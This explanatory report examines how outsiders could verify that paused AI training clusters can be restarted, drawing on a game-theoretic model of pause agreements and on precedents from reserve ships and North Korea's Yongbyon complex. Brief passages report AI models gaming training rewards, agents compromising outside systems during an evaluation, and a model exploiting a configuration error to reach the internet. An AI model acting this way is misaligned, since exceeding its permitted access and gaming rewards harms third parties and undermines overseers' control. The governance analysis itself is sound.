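# Verifying that paused AI training compute can be restarted without exposing sensitive details

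## What it means for paused AI compute to be restartable

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train a single AI model. Training can stop for months or years because the company that owns the cluster chooses to stop, a government orders it to, or an agreement with competitors or other states requires it. The machines remain, but restarting training may be slow or impossible because idle equipment deteriorates, parts go missing and staff leave. Paused compute is restartable to the extent that it could go back to training within a known time and at a known speed.

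The operator, meaning the company or state that runs the cluster, can find out whether paused compute is restartable by switching the machines on. Everyone else depends on evidence that the operator supplies or permits. A verifier is an outside party that checks the operator's claims, such as an auditor, a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival state. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, similarly distinguishes developers who examine a system under their own control from outsiders who only receive signals of compliance from whoever runs it. The outsiders face all the technical difficulties that developers do, and further ones.

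Most research on verification is about how to prove that chips are not doing something forbidden. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "reversibility once safety is assured" among the things that the design of a halt must consider. But the measures it catalogues are for tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring workloads or shutting hardware off, and none of them tests whether the hardware would still train a model. The focus was much the same a year later, when over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. The topics in FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) include zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement about data without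 revealing the data, and confidential computing, in which a chip shields a computation from the machine's owner. Such chips can also produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of the device's identity and the software it is running. These tools mainly help to establish what a computer is or what it has done, and a good deal of any judgement about whether an idle one would still work is inference.

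### The parts of a cluster

A hypothetical cluster has 2,000 servers, each a single machine with eight AI chips, for a total of 16,000 chips. Its operator switched it off a year ago. An AI chip is a processor with fast memory attached that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, a round figure for eight-chip machines sold in 2023 and 2024, the servers alone need about 20 megawatts during training.

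No single chip could train a leading model in a reasonable time, so engineers spread the work across thousands of chips. In each step of a typical run, every server processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips exchange these results over a network called the interconnect, then update the model and begin the next step. Because fast chips have to wait for slow ones, one bad cable or overheating server can hold up a whole cluster of 2,000 servers. The cluster may therefore fail even if every server passes a test on its own.

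Storage systems hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model and its training state from which a run can resume. Anthropic used one in February 2026, during reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) on its model Mythos Preview. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An operator who had lost every checkpoint during a year's shutdown could start a new run on healthy hardware but could not continue the old one, so a promise to "resume training" needs to specify whether it means continuing the old run or starting a new one.

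A restart also needs the building's transformers, switchgear and backup batteries to power the servers, and its pumps, pipes and fans to remove the heat. The software must be in compatible versions, from the low-level code inside each chip to the scheduler that assigns jobs and the training program. Someone must also have kept the cryptographic keys that unlock the storage.

Staff would be the hardest part for an outsider to count. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated researchers out of reinforcement learning and pretraining, the long first stage of training. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Those people had stayed with the company, but after a year with nothing to run, the operator of the example cluster might have to hire new people to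 restart it.

### Three states and a clock

A paused cluster can be in one of three states, depending on how much of this equipment stays on. In powered idle, the cluster is on but has no job. In warm standby, the cooling and management systems run, but most of the chips do not. In cold storage, everything is off and the operator has taken steps to preserve the equipment. The example cluster is in cold storage.

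Restarting should take longest from cold storage, and the electricity bill should be highest in powered idle. When the worry is secret use, powered idle is probably harder to verify than cold storage, since a cluster in powered idle could begin a forbidden job within minutes, while one in cold storage draws almost no power and would have to be visibly powered up first. Some pauses would fit none of the three states. Under one plan that Barnett and colleagues outline, the authorities might switch chips off completely or permit some verified workloads, and in the second case the machines keep running.

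Restart time is the time from the decision to resume until the cluster trains at a stated share of its former speed. If the operator of the example cluster promises 90 percent of former speed within 30 days, those 30 days include any time spent hiring, ordering parts or arranging a grid connection.

"Former speed" is ambiguous. When OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its models in August 2026, it estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, which means running a model to get its output, because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward. A run restarted under similar rules could therefore be slower than before even if the hardware worked perfectly. The operator and the verifier would have to agree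 beforehand whether the 90 percent refers to what the chips can do or to how fast a run progresses under the rules in force at the time.

### The non-use claim and the readiness claim

The non-use claim is that a cluster is not running forbidden work. The readiness claim is that it could resume training within a stated time and at a stated capacity. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

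Suppose that eight months into the shutdown, the operator of the example cluster sold the interconnect's switches to raise cash. No chip has run since the shutdown and the electricity meters show almost no power use, so the non-use claim is true. The readiness claim is false, because 16,000 working chips cannot share a training run without a network, and new switches might take months to arrive. Suppose instead that the operator kept everything and has been training in secret at full speed. The training proves that the cluster is ready, but it makes the non-use claim false.

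The same example suggests why evidence for one claim can weaken the case for the other. A year of near-zero power readings supports non-use but doesn't show whether the chips still work. The most direct evidence of readiness is a restart test, a supervised trial in which the operator switches on some or all of the cluster and runs agreed harmless work. During the test, the verifier can no longer rely on low power readings as evidence of non-use and needs some other assurance about what the chips are computing.

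A cluster's readiness to restart can change after it is tested. A test passed in March is weaker evidence by December, because readiness depends on later conditions, such as whether the local grid still has 20 megawatts to spare. Whether the cluster ran forbidden work last March, by contrast, is a settled fact, even if no outsider knows it.

### Who wants proof, and of what

The motives that follow are inferences from each party's position, except where a source is named.

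A government that joins a pause will want to know that it can leave if the safety problem is solved or the agreement collapses. A slow restart could let competitors gain ground. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, estimates that if OpenAI paused alone for a month, its competitors would get about a month ahead, and further ahead once AI systems do all of the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Three unplanned months of repairs would use up half of a six-month lead. The government therefore wants a restart to take no more than 30 days.

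A rival state wants a minimum restart time, so it would object to a cluster that could be training again by the next day, even though the first government would welcome one. The rival fears a breakout, which is a secret or sudden return to forbidden training. A slow restart gives it a longer response window, the time in which it can detect the breakout and still respond effectively.

A supervised restart can establish an upper limit on restart time, but not a lower one. If the example cluster restarts in 20 days under supervision, the verifier knows that 20 days are enough but not that they are necessary, because the operator may have worked slowly on purpose. Operators have a motive to work slowly in front of a rival and to exaggerate their speed to their own government. A rival would therefore look for physical limits on restart speed, such as essential parts in someone else's custody.

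Lenders and insurers care about the cluster as property. A bank that has taken the chips as security for a loan wants to know how much they would sell for if the borrower defaulted. It might be satisfied with servers that each work on their own, since a buyer could install them elsewhere, and it has little reason to care about checkpoints or staff. An insurer would want records of the equipment's condition before and after the shutdown, to tell new damage from old. Both would probably dislike the measures that reassure a rival, because a chip with a missing part or a remote lock is harder to sell.

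### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped specific training work in 2026, but neither has described switching off a cluster.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and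 was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the number of idle chips. The machines probably stayed on, and many changed tasks, because so much other work continued and the company moved safety and alignment workloads into its hardened environments first. Paused workloads resumed as each met new security requirements. This is useful evidence of how much time software changes and approvals can add to a restart, but it reveals almost nothing about hardware that has been powered off for a year.

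A second pause at OpenAI began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and lasted 11 days. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found, so some of the hardware was certainly in use.

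Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks in the summer after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitoring tool. Anthropic did not say in its post what the chips did in the meantime.

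In November Anthropic went further and postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident prompted it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, while it was still under way, and WPXI reports that he will extend it if safety progress falls short by January. Because pretraining had not begun, there was no interrupted run to resume. The hardware was also changing, since Anthropic was using the time to set up new computing systems that protect weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

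Outsiders had little part in any of this. When OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which mentions no check. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, came closer to checking. In a pilot review, they found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and even a full verification would have covered only the safeguards. None of these reports describes an outsider confirming that training had stopped or how fast it resumed.

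Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. Six METR employees are to have access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment team, excluding user data, legal material and model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The arrangement resembles managed access in arms control, which means inspection under agreed limits. The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns the speed of research, not idle hardware, but it suggests how much an outside inspector may be able to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A training cluster's layout and the failure rates of its parts could well count as such information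 too.

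## How restart time affects whether a pause agreement holds

If two states pause AI training together and one attempts a breakout, the other could protest or impose sanctions, but its most direct response would be to resume training too. This works only if it happens before the cheater has pulled ahead, so a slow restart makes cheating more tempting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives a model for calculating how slow a restart can be before an agreement stops holding.

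### Catching up against restarting

In Gan's model, one country leads in AI and the other follows six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research, so the gap stays the same. Then the follower secretly resumes. The leader takes time to find out (the detection delay) and more time to resume its own work (the restart time). Any weeks its government spends debating a response would also count. The leader stays ahead if these delays add up to less than the catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position.

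The follower catches up partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows. In the baseline, diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research, with half the leader's compute, would close the same gap in six months.

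Nobody trains a more capable model during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. A later breakout can therefore use more compute, and catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years. By then, the leader's visible lead hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to react. Finding out after ten months would be soon enough if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but if it cheated at month 12, it would already have overtaken the leader.

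### The critical window

Gan works out how much time detection needs by treating a breakout as a gamble. For each country, cooperation is worth 2.5 units before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1.0. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, while waiting as the rival advances is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other side restarts and both end up in the open race. On average, cheating is therefore no better than cooperating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent.

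Inspectors can reach a 32 percent chance of a timely finding by searching hard for a short time or lightly for a long time. If they would make an average of m findings a month when a secret programme exists, and each finding remains useful for w months, the chance is 1 − e^(−mw). This equals 32 percent when mw is 0.383, the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0).

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price of 27 units per monthly finding, the most that either will pay for is 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months. This is the critical window, the shortest time for detection at which monitoring that both countries are willing to pay for still deters a breakout. The agreement can therefore hold only while

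catch-up time ≥ restart time + critical window.

If paused compute can be restarted instantly, both countries can do better by joining the agreement and complying than by racing until month 18.9. That date moves up to month 14.8 with a one-month restart and to month 10.9 with a two-month restart, or about four months earlier for each month of restart time.

Subtracting 6.89 months from Gan's catch-up times gives the slowest restart that the agreement can tolerate at each point:

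| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Slowest tolerable restart (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.11 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.36 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.72 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 5.74 | none |

At month 12, a leader that can restart in one month has 7.61 months in which a finding is still useful. Deterrence then requires 0.050 findings a month, a rate both countries will accept. If the restart takes two months, only 6.61 months remain and deterrence requires 0.058 findings a month, which is more than either will accept. The longest restart time that keeps the rate acceptable to both is about 1.7 months, or 52 days. The example cluster from the previous section, which promises to restart within 30 days, would meet this limit at month 12. Three months of unplanned repairs would put it well over the limit.

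Both countries in the model know how long a restart takes. In reality the follower would have to estimate it, and whether the threat deterred the follower would depend on that estimate. If the leader could restart in one month but the follower believed it would take two, the threat would stop deterring the follower at month 10.9 instead of month 14.8. This is probably the best argument for verifying readiness, although it is an inference from the model and Gan does not make it.

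Cheaper monitoring helps more than a faster restart. If monitoring costs half as much, an agreement with a two-month restart lasts until month 25.4, which is longer than the baseline agreement lasts with an instant restart. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting, no matter how fast the restart is.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The inputs are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the technology, and the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The dates are sensitive to such choices. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the critical window, so the baseline agreement could never begin. The price of monitoring includes the resources spent on it but not the security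 risk of letting a rival look inside one's data centres.

Two simplifications in Gan's model matter especially for restart time. First, the model assumes that a restart either comes in time and fully restores the leader's position, or comes too late to help at all. It leaves out partial recovery, such as a cluster that comes back at 60 percent of its former speed, although that seems likely after a long shutdown. Second, the model treats being overtaken as a lasting loss. In the same simulation, however, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the first day would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A fast restart therefore matters only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

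The downward trend is more believable than any of the dates. Gan varies the follower's compute, the two countries' stakes and the size of lead that would be decisive. In every case where there is time to respond, that time is shorter at month 24 than at the start.

Even a successful agreement in this model leaves a lot of risk. A 32 percent chance of timely detection makes cheating a poor bet, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of avoiding timely detection. To reduce that risk, a government would need more monitoring or a longer window for detection, which requires a faster restart.

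### When the threat to restart is not credible

The ability to restart quickly does not deter a rival that expects the leader not to use it. A government might prefer to fall behind rather than restart and join a race that could end in catastrophe. In Gan's model, the threat to restart is credible only if the strategic value a restart would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra development cost plus the expected loss from the added danger. With the baseline inputs, the weighted value is 1.2 and the combined cost and loss is 0.8, so the leader would restart.

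Those inputs include a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's more pessimistic scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4.

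If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat to resume it is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement can hold only through month 0.1. A restart test could prove that a cluster works, but whether a government would restart the cluster depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be.

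### The case against a fast restart

A country could use its paused chips to respond to a breakout or to start one. In Gan's model, the follower begins its secret programme immediately, with no restart time. If it had to restart a paused cluster instead, and both countries needed two months to do so, the follower's delay would roughly offset the two months that the leader loses after the alarm. Inspectors would also be more likely to notice the programme, since it is hard to power up a 20-megawatt cluster discreetly. This reasoning extends Gan's model, and it suggests that slow restarts harm an agreement mainly when the honest side takes longer to restart than the cheater.

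The honest side may well be slower to restart. A cheater can choose when to restart and can order parts or hire engineers beforehand under some pretext, while the honest side starts from whatever condition its cluster is in that day. The cheater might also use chips that it never declared and never paused. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, cites one project member's estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute. A reply from the same team in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the limit at about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Even these small amounts could matter, because the follower in Gan's baseline does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support,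 and learns the rest from the leader.

A more serious worry is that computing power built up during a pause would make any breakout much faster. The fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors at an accelerating pace. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster, and under its plan compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* concludes that if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the deal, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and a single day in the second.

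At those speeds, a cluster that takes 30 days to restart cannot respond to a breakout in time, however well the operator has maintained it, because the explosion is over in 14 days. Each side would also know that the other could win within days, and fear of that could lead it to break out first. In Gan's model, by contrast, readiness to restart deters a breakout because catching up takes many months.

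How much this matters depends on what one expects without a pause. As Forethought points out, someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction has little to lose from a faster one. The potential loss is much greater for someone who thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion altogether.

### Preserving, limiting or removing readiness

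An agreement could preserve readiness by letting both sides keep their clusters in warm standby and test them regularly. This fits Gan's condition best because it keeps restart time close to zero, but it also lets either side break out almost as quickly. Over a pause of many years, operators would have to replace old machines, probably with faster ones, so maintenance would add computing power unless the agreement capped the total.

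The agreement could instead set a minimum restart time, as negotiators have done for nuclear reactors, and back it with outside custody of essential parts. A 30-day minimum would fit within the model's limits until about month 14.8, even if a cheater with hidden chips avoided the delay entirely. Verification would be harder, because a supervised restart can confirm only that a cluster would not take much longer than the minimum, and the verifier would also have to establish that it cannot restart sooner.

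Removing readiness means dismantling clusters or destroying chips, so that a breakout on declared hardware takes as long as rebuilding. The delay may be shorter than it seems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months, so the delay would be short if a country still had chips or could make them. Dismantling would also leave the honest side without the means to respond and make any hidden stockpile more of an advantage, because a few thousand secret chips matter more when there are hardly any others.

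Forethought leans towards a milder form of removal, in which states ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, catch-up time falls as compute grows, and fixing the amount of hardware would stop that growth. But software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than better software, since developers can run large models whose written reasoning people can read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but it would begin with software because states could add hardware later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

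### Plan A

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, keeps a small amount of compute ready and prepares the rest for destruction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project published the plan in July 2026 as a way to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs only in audited clusters.

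Plan A deliberately lets compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that states can guard chips physically, and that having plenty of chips lets them use safer but less efficient methods of building AI. To limit the danger if the deal fails, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country would also need the other's regular permission to keep its chips running. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its exposed data centres as it withdrew, so that the other could not seize them.

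Each side would then fall back on an agreed reserve that the plan calls "cold storage". The name describes the reserve's purpose, and its machines need not be switched off. Forethought says the reserve would be split 80 percent to the United States, 8 percent to China and 12 percent to everyone else, matching their shares before the deal. A readiness claim under Plan A would mostly concern this reserve. Each country would want assurance that its own reserve works and that the other's is no larger than agreed. Any chips in the reserve that were made before the deal would be at least ten years old by 2040.

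The plan therefore relies much more on a threat to destroy compute than on a threat to restart it. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy compute. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between a race and the certain loss of both countries' data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Destruction would not help China win the race that followed, since the United States could copy its models elsewhere first. A government would destroy compute only if it remained convinced that a race was unacceptably dangerous. The threat to restart, by contrast, is credible only to a government that thinks a race is survivable.

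A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline, but compute would grow more slowly in Plan A. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, while the AI Futures Project's figures, which Forethought quotes, imply that it grows between about 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. By month 18.9 of Gan's pause, compute has grown about ninefold. At the middle of Plan A's range, that much growth would take a little under five years. This rough conversion counts only total growth, but it suggests that a five-year pause might hold. However, Plan A makes research public and lets China nearly catch up in compute, and in Gan's model, countries that are nearly equal have much less time to respond. If the two countries were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, the baseline agreement would last until month 12.4.

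### How a pause would end

Plan A sets a date for restarting, but the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that it has no real decision procedures. According to the essay, the plan describes at length how to make compute visible and how each side could destroy the other's, but this is only half of a deal. The gap could lengthen restart time, since a government with no agreed way to decide could spend weeks deciding.

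Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. The paper's agreement caps the computing power used to train a single AI system and leaves the clusters running. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement for good. Finke expects the cap to rise in steps, so operators could return to full-scale training gradually.

The comparable treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, mostly set out how a single state may leave. None specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke therefore recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five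 years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. Construction could take as little as four months, and members need to be free to act before the data centre opens. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods.

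A state whose clusters took six months to restart would gain little from a four-month notice period, because the newcomer's data centre would open first. Four months would also be far too long to wait after a proven violation. If the injured side had to wait that long before resuming, Gan's condition would require a catch-up time of at least 10.89 months, and the baseline catch-up time falls below that around month four. An agreement that relied on restarts for deterrence would need a separate, much quicker right to resume once inspectors confirmed a breakout.

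Fixed end dates have mixed effects. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend the final months preparing for a surge, which would make legitimate preparation hard to tell from cheating. In Gan's model, a scheduled restart protects the leader, because a follower that breaks the pause near the end has no time to overtake before the leader resumes. In the baseline, this protection begins at month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. It works only if the leader's cluster is ready on the scheduled day.

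Some proposals set no end date for the pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a global halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without catastrophic risk, and says this might take decades. After decades, hardly any of today's hardware would be worth restarting, so readiness would have to mean the ability to build new clusters, which is much harder to test than whether existing ones switch on.

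### Whether states would stay committed

Verification may matter less than all this implies. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. A deal that let China catch up would be hard to sell in Washington, and one that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman adds that data centres deliberately left exposed to attack could tempt either side to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm.

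Plan A largely accepts the premise. Friedman reports that it gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates breakdown as a bigger risk than secret projects, which it gives about a 20 percent chance of overtaking the deal or being on track to do so. Plan A aims to make failure less dangerous by destroying the new compute and returning both countries to something like their earlier positions.

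That answer has the same problem of shifting power. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 percent, which is more than half the US share. In the reserves, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. China would have good reason to resist a return to the old balance, which the United States would have less reason to fear.

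Gan's model partly supports Friedman. Both countries could still race even when cooperation is supportable, and a change in the stakes can shorten an agreement even if the hardware stays the same. If the leader could expect to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last month in which cooperation is supportable would move from 18.9 to 10.8. But the terms of an agreement can also make cooperation worth more to both countries. If they committed to the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would remain supportable until month 25.5.

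Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, withdrawal periods and concessions that each side can reverse. Verifying that paused clusters can restart would be at least as important under this approach as in Plan A, since a state can reverse a pause only if its clusters still work.

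## How restart readiness has been checked for ships, reactors and power plants

Governments and grid operators often keep expensive equipment idle and need to know how quickly it could return to use. The US government keeps cargo ships in port for wartime, and for decades it has estimated how soon it could resume nuclear tests. PJM, a US electricity market, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. At Yongbyon in North Korea, the aim was to make a nuclear complex slower to restart, but the negotiators also needed an estimate of the delay.

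### Reserve cargo ships

The Ready Reserve Force is a fleet of ships that would carry army and marine equipment at the start of a war. Each ship must be fully operational within five or ten days of an order, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). The US Maritime Administration owns the ships and pays private companies to run them. The US Department of Transportation keeps maintenance crews on the priority ships, which is much like keeping a paused cluster on warm standby.

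Since 1994 the military has checked the deadlines with no-notice exercises called Turbo Activation. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, a ship's operator has five days to assemble a full crew, make the living quarters habitable and get the cargo gear ready, and a sea trial usually follows immediately. In September 2019 US Transportation Command activated 33 of 61 government-owned ships at once, its largest test ever. The 61 were apparently the 46 ships then in the Ready Reserve Force and 15 belonging to Military Sealift Command, which provides sea transport for the armed forces.

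The command concluded that less than half of the fleet would be fully prepared to sail in a major operation, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019). The fleet's "qualitative mission success rate" was 40.7 percent.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) compared contractors' reports on Military Sealift Command's 15 ships in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 with what inspectors found aboard, and concluded that contractors had overstated the ships' readiness. In 32 instances, inspectors found faults that, in the auditors' view, required the contractor to report that the ship could not sail or had lost one of its primary missions. Contractors filed that report four times. One ship, the *Benavidez*, remained listed as available for 43 days despite major faults. The records also understated how often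 three ships were available.

Part of the trouble was that the Maritime Administration's contractors and Military Sealift Command used different criteria to decide whether a ship was "ready". One ship was listed as available for 99 days with a fault that would have disqualified it under Military Sealift Command's rules. Officials also counted ships that were "available with limitations" in the fleet's total cargo space, apparently at full capacity.

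Transportation Command objected that a major fault does not always keep a ship in port and that the auditors had misunderstood the ships' engineering. It said that a technical authority had cleared the *Benavidez* to sail with sheared bolts on a turbocharger mounting, but the auditors asked for that assessment and never received it. Transportation Command and the auditors belonged to the same department and had the same inspection reports, but they could not agree on whether a ship was ready. Ordering the ship to sea would have tested its readiness more directly than reviewing those reports.

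Contractors also had a reason to report optimistically. Their pay depends on a ship's status, so reporting a fault can cost them money, as gCaptain's *America's Surge Sealift* points out.

The public cannot compare the reported and demonstrated figures directly, because the Pentagon redacted the fleet's readiness target and reported totals from the audit. It did release the overall result of the 2019 exercise, but that result covered only the first days of a war. The Maritime Administrator told Defense News that the exercise did not show whether there would be enough relief crews for a long operation, and that engineers who could run the older steam-powered ships were scarce.

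Ships become harder to keep ready as they age. In 2018 the navy planned to extend the lives of 31 ships by ten years each, but by February 2025 it had done so for only six. Officials told the DoD Inspector General that extensions were increasingly costly and typically did not ensure better readiness. Turbo Activation continues, and *TURBO* (Bryson, 2026) shows soldiers overseeing the unloading of containers during an exercise in June 2026.

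### The Yongbyon nuclear complex

North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex produced plutonium for its weapons. One plant made fuel, a small reactor irradiated it, and a reprocessing plant extracted plutonium from the spent fuel. North Korea shut down all three in July 2007 under an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sealed them. Seals help inspectors notice a restart but barely slow it down. In August the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies still rated the shutdown "readily reversible".

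The six governments therefore agreed on "disablement", which meant altering the plants so that restarting them would take more time and effort, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress*. Experts from the United States, China and Russia visited in September to help plan the steps, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford nuclear scientist, inspected the results in February 2008. His findings appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). North Korean workers had taken out furnaces, lathes and tanks at the fuel plant, cut pipes in the reactor's cooling system, stripped the wooden interior from its cooling tower and removed the machinery that moved spent fuel into the reprocessing plant. They were also unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. Hecker estimated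 how much time the main measures would add:

| Measure | Done by February 2008? | Expected effect on a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the cooling tower | Yes | A year to rebuild, said the chief engineer; Hecker thought much less |
| Remove fuel-making equipment | Yes | Close to a year to prepare a new load of fuel |
| Remove machinery at the reprocessing plant | Yes | Months to reverse |
| Bend the unused fuel rods in storage | No | Several more months |
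| Sell the unused fuel rods | No | About another year |

These times can't be added together, because workers could do several repairs at once. Hecker expected a restart of the whole complex to take 6 to 12 months with only a quarter of the fuel unloaded. If North Korea finished unloading and also gave up or spoiled its unused fuel, he expected the restart to take 12 to 18 months.

North Korea controlled how quickly the restart time grew by changing how fast it unloaded the fuel rods. It began at 80 rods a day, which would have emptied the reactor in 100 days, then slowed to 30 a day because promised fuel oil was arriving late. It also kept all the equipment it had removed. Hecker thought its leaders had decided to give up plutonium production if the other countries kept their promises, and were keeping the equipment in case those countries didn't.

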